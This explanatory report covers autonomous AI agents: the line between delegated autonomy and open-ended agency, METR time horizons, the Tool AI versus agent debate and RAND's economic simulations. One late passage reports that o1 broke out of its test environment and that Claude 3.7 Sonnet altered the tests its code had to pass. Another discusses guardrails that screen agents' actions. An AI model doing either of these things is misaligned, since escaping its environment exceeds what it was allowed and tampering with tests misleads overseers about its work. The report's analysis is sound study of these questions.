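# Who would build and release autonomous AI agents with open-ended agency, and what would restrain them

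## What counts as an autonomous agent with open-ended agency

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through software, accounts or machines. For example, an agent with access to a calendar can move a meeting and write to the people invited, whereas a chatbot would only describe the steps. Computer scientists used the word "agent" for such programs in the 1990s, but most agents now on sale run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Companies began to market them in earnest at the end of 2024. Some agents need a person's consent at every step, while others work for hours on a single instruction. An agent might also go on choosing new goals for as long as its computer stayed on. It is harder to say who would build that kind of agent, who would let outsiders use it and what might stop them than it is for an agent that halts when it finishes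 a job.

The industry's terms do little to distinguish these. CSIS's *Lost in Definition*, a policy brief from a Washington think tank, compared the definitions that leading firms publish and found that autonomy is the only feature they all require. The firms differ even on autonomy. IBM and Amazon's cloud division describe a spectrum that starts with simple rule-following programs, OpenAI and IBM exclude chatbots, and McKinsey seems to count a customer-service chatbot as a rudimentary agent. A government office that orders "agentic capabilities" may therefore receive little more than a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than the buyer realised.

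CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject and chose to treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans and adapts independently, and the more directly it acts. A program that carries out a cyber intrusion is more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker, and an AI that ran a company would be more agentic than a personal assistant. This definition is sensible, but it doesn't consider who chose the system's goals.

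### Tools, agents and the harness

Tool AI is an AI system that answers or recommends while a person decides and acts. One and the same model can serve as Tool AI in the morning and as an agent in the afternoon, because much of the difference lies in the harness: the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a loop in which to act. (Many engineers call it a scaffold.)

At each step of the loop, the harness sends the model the task and a full record of what has happened so far. The model replies with an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the run reaches a limit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses this kind of loop in the tests for its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and limits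 both time and tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

Small changes to the harness, without training a new model, can produce a persistent agent, which keeps running and keeps its memory between tasks. The harness saves notes to a file, and a timer or an incoming message restarts the loop. The developer of an agent is whoever trains the model or writes the harness, so one agent may have two developers who have never met. The deployer, who sets the agent to work and gives it access to systems, may be a third party.

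### Delegated autonomy and open-ended agency

An agent has delegated autonomy when it works without step-by-step approval on a task that a person set and can end. It has open-ended agency when it continues to choose and pursue goals with no fixed task, end point or list of permitted actions.

An agent can choose its own smaller goals without having open-ended agency. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to make the shop's website load faster. The agent will set itself smaller goals, such as timing each page, finding the slowest and shrinking its pictures. These all serve the task, and once the pages load quickly, the agent has nothing left to do. An agent with open-ended agency would then find itself another project, perhaps changing the shop's prices or doing something unrelated to the shop.

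Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, drew a closely related distinction. He defined "agentic planning" as using a model of the world to make plans towards an objective and then carrying them out. He deliberately did not require the planning to be ongoing, so a system can qualify even if it has no objectives until someone gives it a task. MuZero, a program that learns chess, Go and Atari games, qualifies although it has nothing to pursue between games. Delegated autonomy requires only this kind of planning, while open-ended agency requires objectives that persist after any particular task is over.

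An ongoing objective is not enough to make an agent's agency open-ended. An agent told to keep a server running has an objective that never expires, but its task is fixed and it may be limited to a short list of commands. Carlsmith's notion of a planner is in one respect wider than the everyday notion of an agent, since he allows that a system that can only answer questions might count. His notion concerns how a system arrives at its output, while the distinction between Tool AI and an agent concerns who acts on that output.

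A broad instruction can also blur the line between delegated autonomy and open-ended agency. "Make money" is formally a task set by a person, but it specifies no method and no amount at which the work is complete. An agent given this instruction and full internet access would, in practice, have close to open-ended agency. Open-ended agency is better treated as a matter of degree that depends on how tightly an agent's task, end point and permitted actions constrain it. Whether someone can switch the agent off is a separate matter. Delegated autonomy includes an off switch by definition, while an agent with open-ended agency may or may not have one.

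### The scale of Mitchell and colleagues

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to grade autonomy in language-model agents, ranks systems on five levels by how much of a program's course the model decides. The researchers, who work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, adapted the scale from earlier work.

| Level | What the model decides | Who is in control |
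|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | The human |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | The human decides how functions work, the system when they run |
| Tool call | Which function to run and with what inputs | The human decides what functions do, the system how they run |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue and what to do next | The human decides which functions exist, the system which to use, when and how |
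| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The system |

A system reaches the top level by writing and running code, not by choosing its own goals, and the example code for that level begins with a user's request. Going by the table alone, a coding agent that writes and tests one short script is fully autonomous, even though a person set the task and can end it. The paper's text is narrower. It refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", which may exclude an agent confined to a sealed-off test environment. An agent that can only call existing functions, such as a browser and an email account, is one level lower, but nothing at that level prevents it from deciding week after week what to use them for. We can therefore infer little from a system's level about whether its agency is open-ended.

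Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people grows with the control they give up. They collected claims about agents from product pages, industry surveys and research papers, sorted them under fourteen values, and assessed how increasing autonomy affects each value. They found that risks to safety, security and privacy grew with autonomy, while for efficiency and assistance both benefits and risks grew. They conclude that full autonomy brings many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. Opponents answer that artificial general intelligence, which they expect to be beneficial, would have to be fully autonomous. The paper's claim of no clear benefit looks weak, because its own review found that assistance increases at every level of autonomy, and the economic case for autonomy rests on that assistance. Collecting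 claims also cannot establish how often the harms occur.

### Five cases

| Case | Acts itself | Persistent | Delegated autonomy | Open-ended agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | No | No | No | No |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes, for one trip | No |
| Coding agent working overnight | Yes | Not beyond the job | Yes | No |
| Personal assistant running all day | Yes | Yes | Yes, under standing instructions | Only if it takes up goals nobody gave it |
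| Agent that pays its own hosting bill | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a person set its task and can end it | Only if it also chooses its goals |

A phone's navigation app finds a route across town, and the driver decides whether to follow it. This is Tool AI, however sophisticated the search. A self-driving car carries out the plan itself. Carlsmith counts various self-driving cars as planners, though he doubts that their models of the world cover much more than maps and the movements of nearby traffic. The passenger names the destination, the car chooses lanes and speeds, and the task ends on arrival. The car therefore has no open-ended agency, even though it can kill someone and makes decisions too fast for anyone to approve each one.

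A long running time also doesn't by itself give an agent open-ended agency. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by late 2025 the AI company Anthropic said its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours, building an entire workplace chat application. But someone had asked Claude for the application, and the job ended when it was finished.

The personal assistant is the hardest of the five to classify. Such an assistant, for example the open-source OpenClaw, watches an inbox and acts when something arrives, so its work has no natural end. A useful question, proposed by CSIS, is what the system may start alone and what needs a person's approval. If the owner has set those limits, for example by telling it to pay any invoice under fifty pounds and ask about the rest, the assistant is using delegated autonomy over a standing task. If it detects that the owner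 is short of money and starts selling the furniture online without being asked, it has started to choose goals.

A self-funding agent earns the money to pay its own hosting bill, so it can keep running if its owner stops paying. This alone doesn't give it open-ended agency, because a trading program could cover its server costs for years and do nothing except trade.

### How long a task agents could complete in 2026

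METR publishes the most widely quoted measure of how much work an agent can do unaided. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, put Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite behind these figures.

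METR says explicitly that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can act alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would, so Claude's 30 hours on the chat application do not mean it has a 30-hour horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

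METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and an automatic way to check the result, which ordinary work often lacks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that Google and OpenAI released about their own staff's use of AI. He found an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has the same success rate on tasks of about 4 hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, while a company's own experts work faster, but Naam thinks the gap is too large for this to be the only cause.

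Open-ended agency would also require the ability to judge what is worth doing. In November 2026 METR added tasks that test judgement, including designing new evaluations for AI models. Its staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model can evidently be good at long tasks but poor at choosing which ones to do. Someone could still build an agent that chooses its own goals, but it would probably choose badly.

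### Building, internal use and release

Building an agent means producing one that works. Internal use means running it only inside the organisation that built it. Release means letting outsiders use it, either as a hosted service or as code or weights that they can copy. A developer can stop after any of these steps, which people debating whether "companies will deploy autonomous agents" often overlook.

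Anthropic's position in the autumn of 2026 illustrates the difference. METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, which by Rodriguez's account included test scores for three unreleased models better than any the public had seen. Anthropic also used its models internally more cautiously than their abilities might suggest. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that research there advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Outsiders learn about internal use only as far as the company permits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

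An agent that an organization uses only internally can still harm outsiders. With web access, for example, it can damage a stranger's server. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an external cost.

A developer can reverse only one of the two forms of release, the hosted service. The model runs on the provider's machines and customers send it requests, so the provider can end everyone's access by switching it off. Providers do retire models. When METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons in January, it covered only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, in part because some were no longer publicly available.

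An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If its publisher takes down the download page, existing copies still work, and the same is true of a harness whose code is public. However, a copied harness that sends requests to a hosted model still depends on the model's provider. The provider is then a gatekeeper, meaning a company whose service the agent needs. It can cut the agent off, but the agent's user can then connect the same harness to an open-weight model.

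## Why an agent that acts can be worth more than a tool that advises

A developer could avoid many of these problems by building only Tool AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about superhuman AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

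Karnofsky described such software as working in two steps. First, the program calculates which action would score highest, given its data. Then a tool displays that action with its likely results and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the steps, they can always have the software display the action instead of taking it. Karnofsky believed the steps could be separated in practically all existing software, and he expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He thought an AGI run as a tool would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than one run as an agent.

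For a time he also suspected that this distinction explained why so few AI experts seemed worried. In 2016 he wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he no longer thought the experts had strong reasons to be unconcerned, because no academic field had the relevant expertise. He did not withdraw the claim that a tool would be safer.

People will have a reason to build agents if agents are worth more than tools, even if tools are safer. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he began in 2016, Gwern Branwen argues that agents are worth more because a person who must approve every action slows the system down, and because a system that can act also learns and reasons better. Either reason could be true without the other, and they face different objections.

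### The human delay

Branwen's point about delay rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Let h be the share of a job's original time that people still spend on it, and let an AI do the rest s times faster than before. The whole job then speeds up by this factor:

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose a job takes people 100 hours. If they keep 10 hours of the work and an AI does the rest 20 times faster, the AI's part takes 4.5 hours and the whole job takes 14.5, which is 6.9 times faster than before. If people keep only one hour, the job takes 5.95 hours, which is 16.8 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the speedup can't exceed 1/h, where h is the share of the job people keep, so the limit is 10 when they keep a tenth.

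| Speed of the AI on its part | People keep 10% | People keep 1% | People keep nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20 times faster | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 200 times faster | 9.6 | 66.9 | 200 |

If people do 10% of a job, handing their share to an AI makes the job about a tenth faster when the AI is twice as fast as they are, but 21 times faster when it is 200 times as fast. Branwen concludes that the better AI gets, the more an owner gains by replacing the person, possibly even with an AI that is worse in other respects. His example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell shares within a fraction of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, the firm can never become more than twice as fast, and it will lose to competitors that have no overseer. But removing the overseer is risky. When faulty software at the trading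 firm Knight Capital began placing bad orders in 2012, the firm lost more than $400 million in under an hour, before its staff could work out what was wrong.

But by the same arithmetic, removing people altogether gains less. If the agent works at 20 times human speed, cutting people's share of the work from 10% to 1% makes the job 2.4 times faster, while cutting the last 1% makes it only 1.2 times faster. An owner could get most of the benefit by having people approve a few important steps and leaving the rest to the agent.

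Amdahl's law also assumes that the agent has to wait for approval. An agent making a trade or choosing a car's next turn does have to wait, but an insurer with ten thousand claims can let agents work on other claims while one awaits approval, and can hire more reviewers if the queue grows. The main cost of review for such work is reviewers' wages. Still, the delay may be longer than the time a reviewer spends reading, because a request made at two in the morning may go unanswered until nine.

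### When review is worth its cost

A reviewer also catches mistakes, so whether to keep one depends on more than speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, discussed this trade-off in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that most software acts without consulting people, contrary to Karnofsky's suggestion that software naturally develops as advice to people. For example, computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without anyone's approval. Yudkowsky said people notice the small part of software that consults them and overlook the rest. He thought that programmers usually leave people out because getting their advice is too much trouble or helps too little.

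Let c be the cost of one review, p the amount by which the chance of an error rises without it, and L the loss from an error. A deployer minimises costs by dropping the reviewer when c is greater than p × L. Suppose a review costs $5 and an error costs $10,000. If skipping the review raises the chance of an error by 0.1 percentage points, the added expected loss is $10, and the reviewer is worth keeping. If it raises the chance by 0.03 points, the added expected loss is $3, and the deployer saves money by dropping the reviewer. The break-even point is 0.05 points.

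It is hard to estimate p, and harder still to estimate the probability of a rare disaster. Suppose the deployer tries the agent without review on 1,000 payments and sees no errors. This result would occur 37% of the time if the true rate of added errors were 0.1%, and 74% of the time if it were 0.03%. The rule gives opposite answers at these two rates, but a trial of 1,000 payments is too small to distinguish them reliably.

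Only errors that the reviewer would have caught count toward p, so an unreliable AI may still not be worth reviewing if its mistakes are hard to see. Yudkowsky imagined a system that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. A person who reads the recommendation can't check how the protein will fold without testing it in a laboratory, which would make c much larger. Branwen reports that OpenAI had a milder version of this problem when people rated its language models' answers, because the raters easily fell for text that was fluent but wrong.

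A human reviewer can even make things worse. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for tactical errors. By the early 2000s, players left most of the play to the program and contributed by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a wrong click. Branwen suspects that airline pilots may also make things worse, since human error now causes most accidents. That evidence is weaker than the evidence from chess, because accident records don't include the accidents that pilots prevented.

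The rule includes only the losses that fall on whoever decides. If $8,000 of the $10,000 loss in the invented example falls on strangers, the deployer expects to lose only $2 per payment by dropping the reviewer, even at the higher error rate. The deployer then saves a net $3 per payment, while everyone together loses $5. When an agent imposes costs on others, the most valuable choice for the deployer can therefore differ from the most valuable choice for society.

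Karnofsky had accepted a version of this reasoning. He wanted his tool to ask before it collected new data, but he allowed that its makers could skip human review of particular steps once experience showed that those steps worked. If a company did the same with payments, emails and code, its tool would gradually become an agent with delegated autonomy, even if the company never decided to build one.

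### Whether the ability to act makes a system smarter

Branwen considers his argument about intelligence the more important of the two. He uses "action" broadly to mean any choice that affects what a system computes or learns. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to work on a hard question and when to consult a database. It can also choose which examples to study during training, and it can run experiments in the world.

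A textbook problem shows the advantage of choosing what to test. Points on a scale from 0 to 1 are safe below an unknown cut-off and unsafe above it, and each test of a point costs money. A system that tests points at random needs about 1,000 tests to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. A system that chooses its own points can test the middle, discard the half that can't contain the cut-off, and repeat, which takes about ten tests. For a permitted error of ε, choosing the points reduces the number of tests from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Few real problems are this simple, and Branwen notes that for many kinds of experiment the gain is only a constant factor, such as 50%.

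He also gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, tried positions that no human game had contained, and became better than any person. For some skills, passive data may be nearly useless. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grips, so a system that only studied those movements could never learn to pick anything up. A system that can act could make progress by trying its best guess and adjusting it.

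Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent that chooses never to act is a tool. He admits this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when not to act, and enough time to benefit from its experiments. The proof also leaves out the harm from the agent's mistakes while it learns, which could be large if it learns on real customers.

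A more basic problem is that nearly all of these choices are compatible with Tool AI. A navigation app can choose how long to search for a route and still leave the driving to someone else. AlphaGo learned by playing, but a person could ask the finished program for advice. Even Karnofsky's tool could collect data through a small set of safe actions approved beforehand. Branwen has good evidence that developers should let systems act during training, but much less evidence that deployers should let finished systems act without approval. The exception is a system that can learn only from the consequences of its actions in real use.

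Branwen offers some evidence of this too, quoting a researcher who worked on YouTube's recommendations. The researcher said that a system trained to consider the later effects of what it recommended brought the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. The example also blurs the boundary between tools and agents. YouTube only suggests videos and Google Maps only suggests routes, but both services can adjust their suggestions according to how millions of people respond. Branwen calls Google Maps a "secret agent" for this reason. Nobody approves its overall effect on a city's traffic, even though a person still approves each trip.

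Others object that language models get most of their intelligence from predicting text, not from learning to act. To make a chatbot, a developer first trains a very large model to predict text from a fixed collection, then uses far less computing to adapt it to conversation. On this view, prediction and action are specialised jobs, and the predictor supplies the intelligence while a thin layer on top lets it act. This described the chatbots of 2022 well, but it describes newer models less well because developers now train them heavily by trial and error on coding and other tasks. Even if the objection is right, it would mean that agents are cheaper to build. A company that already has a powerful predictor would need to add only some training and a harness, and could then avoid the delay of waiting for a human.

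### Three routes to an agent

Carlsmith asks whether developers will have strong incentives to build systems that combine planning with "strategic awareness", which means understanding the world well enough to see, for example, what they could do with more computing power. He describes three ways developers might arrive at such systems.

The most direct reason to build agents is that they are useful. Selling a product or running an experiment requires predicting where each possible action would lead and choosing accordingly, so a system that can't do this will be confined to a narrow range of work. Developers may also build agents because they are cheaper to build with the available techniques. Carlsmith compares this to a world in which flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, so people make flammable tables even if customers would pay as much for fire-resistant ones. Similarly,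 most jobs lack large amounts of training data, so it may be cheaper to train one general planner and adapt it than to automate each job separately.

Planning could also arise unintentionally as systems become more sophisticated. A system trained only to predict text might come to make plans internally because plans help it to predict, and its designers might not be able to tell. Somebody would still have to decide to connect it to a bank account or a server before it could be used as an agent.

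Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, and says he would be considerably reassured if other systems could do the same work. He takes that possibility seriously because translating a language or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require planning, specialised systems may need less of it, and fear of accidents may lead builders to choose something safer. He also thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities an AI will need from how humans do a job. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with less understanding of their surroundings than one might have expected. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, and that this might indicate which kinds of AI would be in demand. It is now much weaker evidence, because companies sell agents.

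### Services, modules and a scientist without goals

Drexler (2019) gives the fullest alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He describes a future in which AI provides services, each with a bounded task, including the task of developing new services. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could. Agents would be one class of product among many, and an AGI agent would offer "no compelling value" beyond what the services already provided.

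Drexler also denies that human oversight has to slow AI research down. People can guide and monitor the research from outside its fast inner loop, and he regards their oversight as a source of value. In terms of Amdahl's law, a person who watches without holding up the next step adds nothing to h. This works well for basic research, where a bad result can stay in the laboratory. Drexler is right to treat applications in the outside world as a separate problem, because someone monitoring payments may notice a mistaken one only after the money has gone.

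As Drexler expected, the leading companies sell AI models as services, mostly to customers who set the task. But he expected developers to build broad abilities by combining narrow ones, whereas these companies sell general models that write code, translate and browse the web.

Carlsmith shows how a set of modules could replace even a chief executive. One system generates business plans, another predicts the earnings from each, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system tries to maximise the company's earnings even though no single module does, so modularity doesn't eliminate the agent. The advantage of modularity is that a person can replace a module, such as the one that judges ethics. Carlsmith warns that this helps only if the person's decisions constrain the other modules,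 and he expects pressure to replace people as those modules become faster.

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative called Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give an estimate of how uncertain each answer was. Scientists could use it for research, and it could also serve as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the probability was too high.

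A guardrail like this would change the break-even rule. If a machine can review an action in a second for a fraction of a cent, the deployer has little reason to drop the review, as long as the machine catches errors at least as well as a person. The main uncertainty is whether it would do so for unusual actions, where data are scarce. If the guardrail worked, it would also make agents safer to use and therefore more attractive, so a non-agentic AI of this kind might well increase the number of agents.

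### From delegated autonomy to open-ended agency

These arguments make a good case for delegated autonomy, at least where review is slow or catches little. They don't yet give anyone a reason to build an agent with open-ended agency. The delay argument is about the time people spend approving steps, and an owner can save that time and still set the task. If a person takes five minutes to describe a job and an agent then works on it for eight hours, the description takes about 1% of the total time. An owner who let the agent choose its own jobs would save those five minutes but lose control over what it worked on.

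Carlsmith's case has the same limit, since planning in his sense can end when the task does. He also notes that many of Drexler's arguments are about self-improving or "unbounded" agents, which Carlsmith is not considering when he discusses usefulness. The two therefore disagree less than they seem to, because one can accept that planners are useful and still doubt that anyone needs an unbounded one.

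Buyers also don't seem to want software that sets its own goals, such as a spreadsheet that starts projects unprompted. Yudkowsky's examples of software that acts without asking, such as the program that adjusts a car's fuel mix, each do one fixed job. A trading program has more freedom, but its owner wants it to pursue the owner's profit and would regard any other goal as a fault.

The argument needs a further premise, and one candidate is that choosing tasks will become the slow step. If the agent could do the eight-hour job in five minutes, describing it would take as long as doing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came close to defending this premise in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that Branwen quotes, he saw great advantage in software that could "discover new tasks in need of doing". But software can discover a task without starting it. It could give its owner a list, and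 the owner could pick from it in much less than five minutes. The owner would drop this check only if the agent chose nearly as well as the owner.

Another possibility is that open-ended agency will emerge whether or not anyone wants it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a version of this view in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that AIs become "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes altered the tests its code was supposed to pass. These cases show that a model may not keep to a list of permitted actions. But both models were working on tasks people had given them, so the cases are poor evidence that a model will take up new goals when its task is over.

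*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, that plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, because the AI itself is often the most capable resource available. A commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and stop would have no reason to create an agent that never stops. The author replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only the tool, and the plan could still include an agent. Both are partly right. The tool might recommend an agent, but an agent with a finite goal, such as making a million paperclips, has no need to continue once it has reached that goal. The danger is greater when a person asks for something that has no end point.

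People might often grant agents open-ended agency because what they really want is broad and has no end. Branwen writes that a traveller wants to be at the destination without driving, and that an investor would rather have a machine that produces money than excellent advice about shares. His reasoning can be taken further. A shop owner wants a faster website in order to sell more, and wants to sell more in order to make a profit. The instruction closest to what the owner wants is therefore "make money", and giving an agent that instruction comes close in practice to granting it open-ended agency. Branwen allows that the law, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many agents failing at once may slow or stop adoption, but he thinks the pressure to adopt agents will always exist.

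Drexler rejects this premise, arguing that competition gives organisations little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. The break-even rule supports him for now. Suppose a company's directors spend $10,000 worth of their time on a decision that could lose the company $50 million. Their involvement pays for itself if it reduces the chance of that loss by more than 0.02 percentage points. Leaving the directors out would also gain the company little speed, because it makes few such decisions in a year. This would change if the directors began to introduce more errors than they caught, as human players did in advanced chess. The company would then do better without them even if their time were free.

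## How large the economic gain from autonomy may be

The case for agents so far rests on single jobs, such as approving a payment or choosing a trade. Sytsma (2025) estimated the economy-wide gain in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, by simulating an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 under two extreme assumptions. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI agents can do people's jobs at least as well as people can, and firms can run as many of them as their computers allow.

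### Two model economies

Both worlds use a standard formula that calculates output from capital (such as machines and buildings), labour and technology. In Tool World, only people count as labour:

Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

In Agent World, labour is people plus agents, weighted by relative productivity:

Y = K^α × (A × (H + wN))^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of agents. The weight w is the number of workers that one agent is worth, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10. The exponent α is capital's share of output, which he sets at 0.35.

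Suppose capital's share of income is one third, there are as many agents as workers, and each agent does the work of two workers. Labour is then three times as large as before. If capital and technology stay the same, output is 3^(2/3), or about 2.08, times as large. Output grows less than labour because the extra labour has to share the same machines and buildings.

Agents also speed up growth by doing research, which raises A. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive, but the number of researchers still depends on the population. In Agent World, one agent does as much research as 1 to 20 people, and the number of agents rises as society buys more computing hardware. The hardware also gets 15% cheaper each year until it costs 1% of its 2025 price. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also increase the number of agents per unit of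 hardware, which is how Sytsma represents agents that replicate themselves. New ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, which counteracts these gains.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| Scenario | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
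| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's, by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and 2.6 points at the median. The report's results table puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at 3.55 times the size of Tool World's, though the report also describes it as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times as large.

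Even that figure is much larger than the typical result. If both economies grew at their median rates for 20 years, Agent World's would end up only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's. The average is higher because in some runs Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude richer. A single run in which it was 1,000 times richer would raise the average ratio by 1.

Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In these runs, agents had little computing power and were only slightly better than people at research. Human researchers in Agent World also get no help from AI tools in the equations, though a real economy could use both agents and tools. This omission probably explains how Agent World could grow more slowly at all.

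The results depended most on how many agents a unit of hardware can support. Sytsma varied this number by a factor of 1,000 and described the range as highly speculative, because nobody has data on it. The simulations are therefore more useful for showing what a large gain would require than for predicting one.

He also estimated the value of agents becoming able to replicate one year sooner. The median was about 60% of a year's GDP, with 90% of runs between 20% and 380%. But the method moves all economic growth forward by a year, including growth that agents didn't cause. By the same method, an economy growing at a steady 2% without any agents would gain about 20% of a year's GDP, so roughly a third of the 60% has little to do with agents.

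### What the model assumes

Sytsma assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. He also assumes that the transition goes smoothly, with no unemployment, unrest or political backlash. He says he is estimating only the benefits of agents, which policymakers would have to weigh against the risks.

Sytsma calculated that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for its slower growth until 2045. The figure is lower the more society dislikes risk, because a cautious planner gives less weight to the few runs with enormous growth. For a catastrophe as damaging as losing 100 years of GDP, Tool World would be the better choice if agents raised the probability of that catastrophe by more than 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. This applies the break-even rule for human reviewers to a whole society.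 Sytsma calls the threshold relatively modest, though it would rise if the growth advantage continued after 2045.

The comparison also mixes autonomy with ability. Agent World has AI at least as capable as people, while Tool World has only narrow, specialised systems. In the model, these tools help only through research and don't directly make ordinary workers more productive. The 3.8 points are therefore the combined gain from having much better AI and letting it act on its own. A world in which one person supervised a hundred highly capable agents might get much of that gain, but the model doesn't include it.

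The model also doesn't show why anyone would build agents with open-ended agency, since owners could assign all of the work. Even replication could be firms deciding to run more copies when hardware gets cheaper.

If agents decided for themselves how often to replicate, the economy could produce a great deal without benefiting people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or more AI. If buyers can't reliably identify machines that copy themselves too readily, those machines take over, until AI produces only more AI and people consume nothing.

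### What firms reported in 2026

Firms have reported much more modest gains so far. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey. Among respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Just 6% both attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant, and that share hadn't grown either.

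The profit questions covered all kinds of AI, so the answers can't isolate the effect of agents. They are also people's impressions rather than audited accounts. In most business functions, the 6% were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents, but they were also more likely to have rules on when a person must check AI output. Well-run companies may simply do both, but the finding doesn't support the idea that companies must remove people to profit from agents.

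Software offers better evidence because it leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. Monthly pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for review, rose from an average of 21.2 per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. This was a 2.09-fold increase, but the researchers' main estimate of the effect of AI itself is 1.46-fold. They consider that closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company gave its staff unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where the tools worked best.

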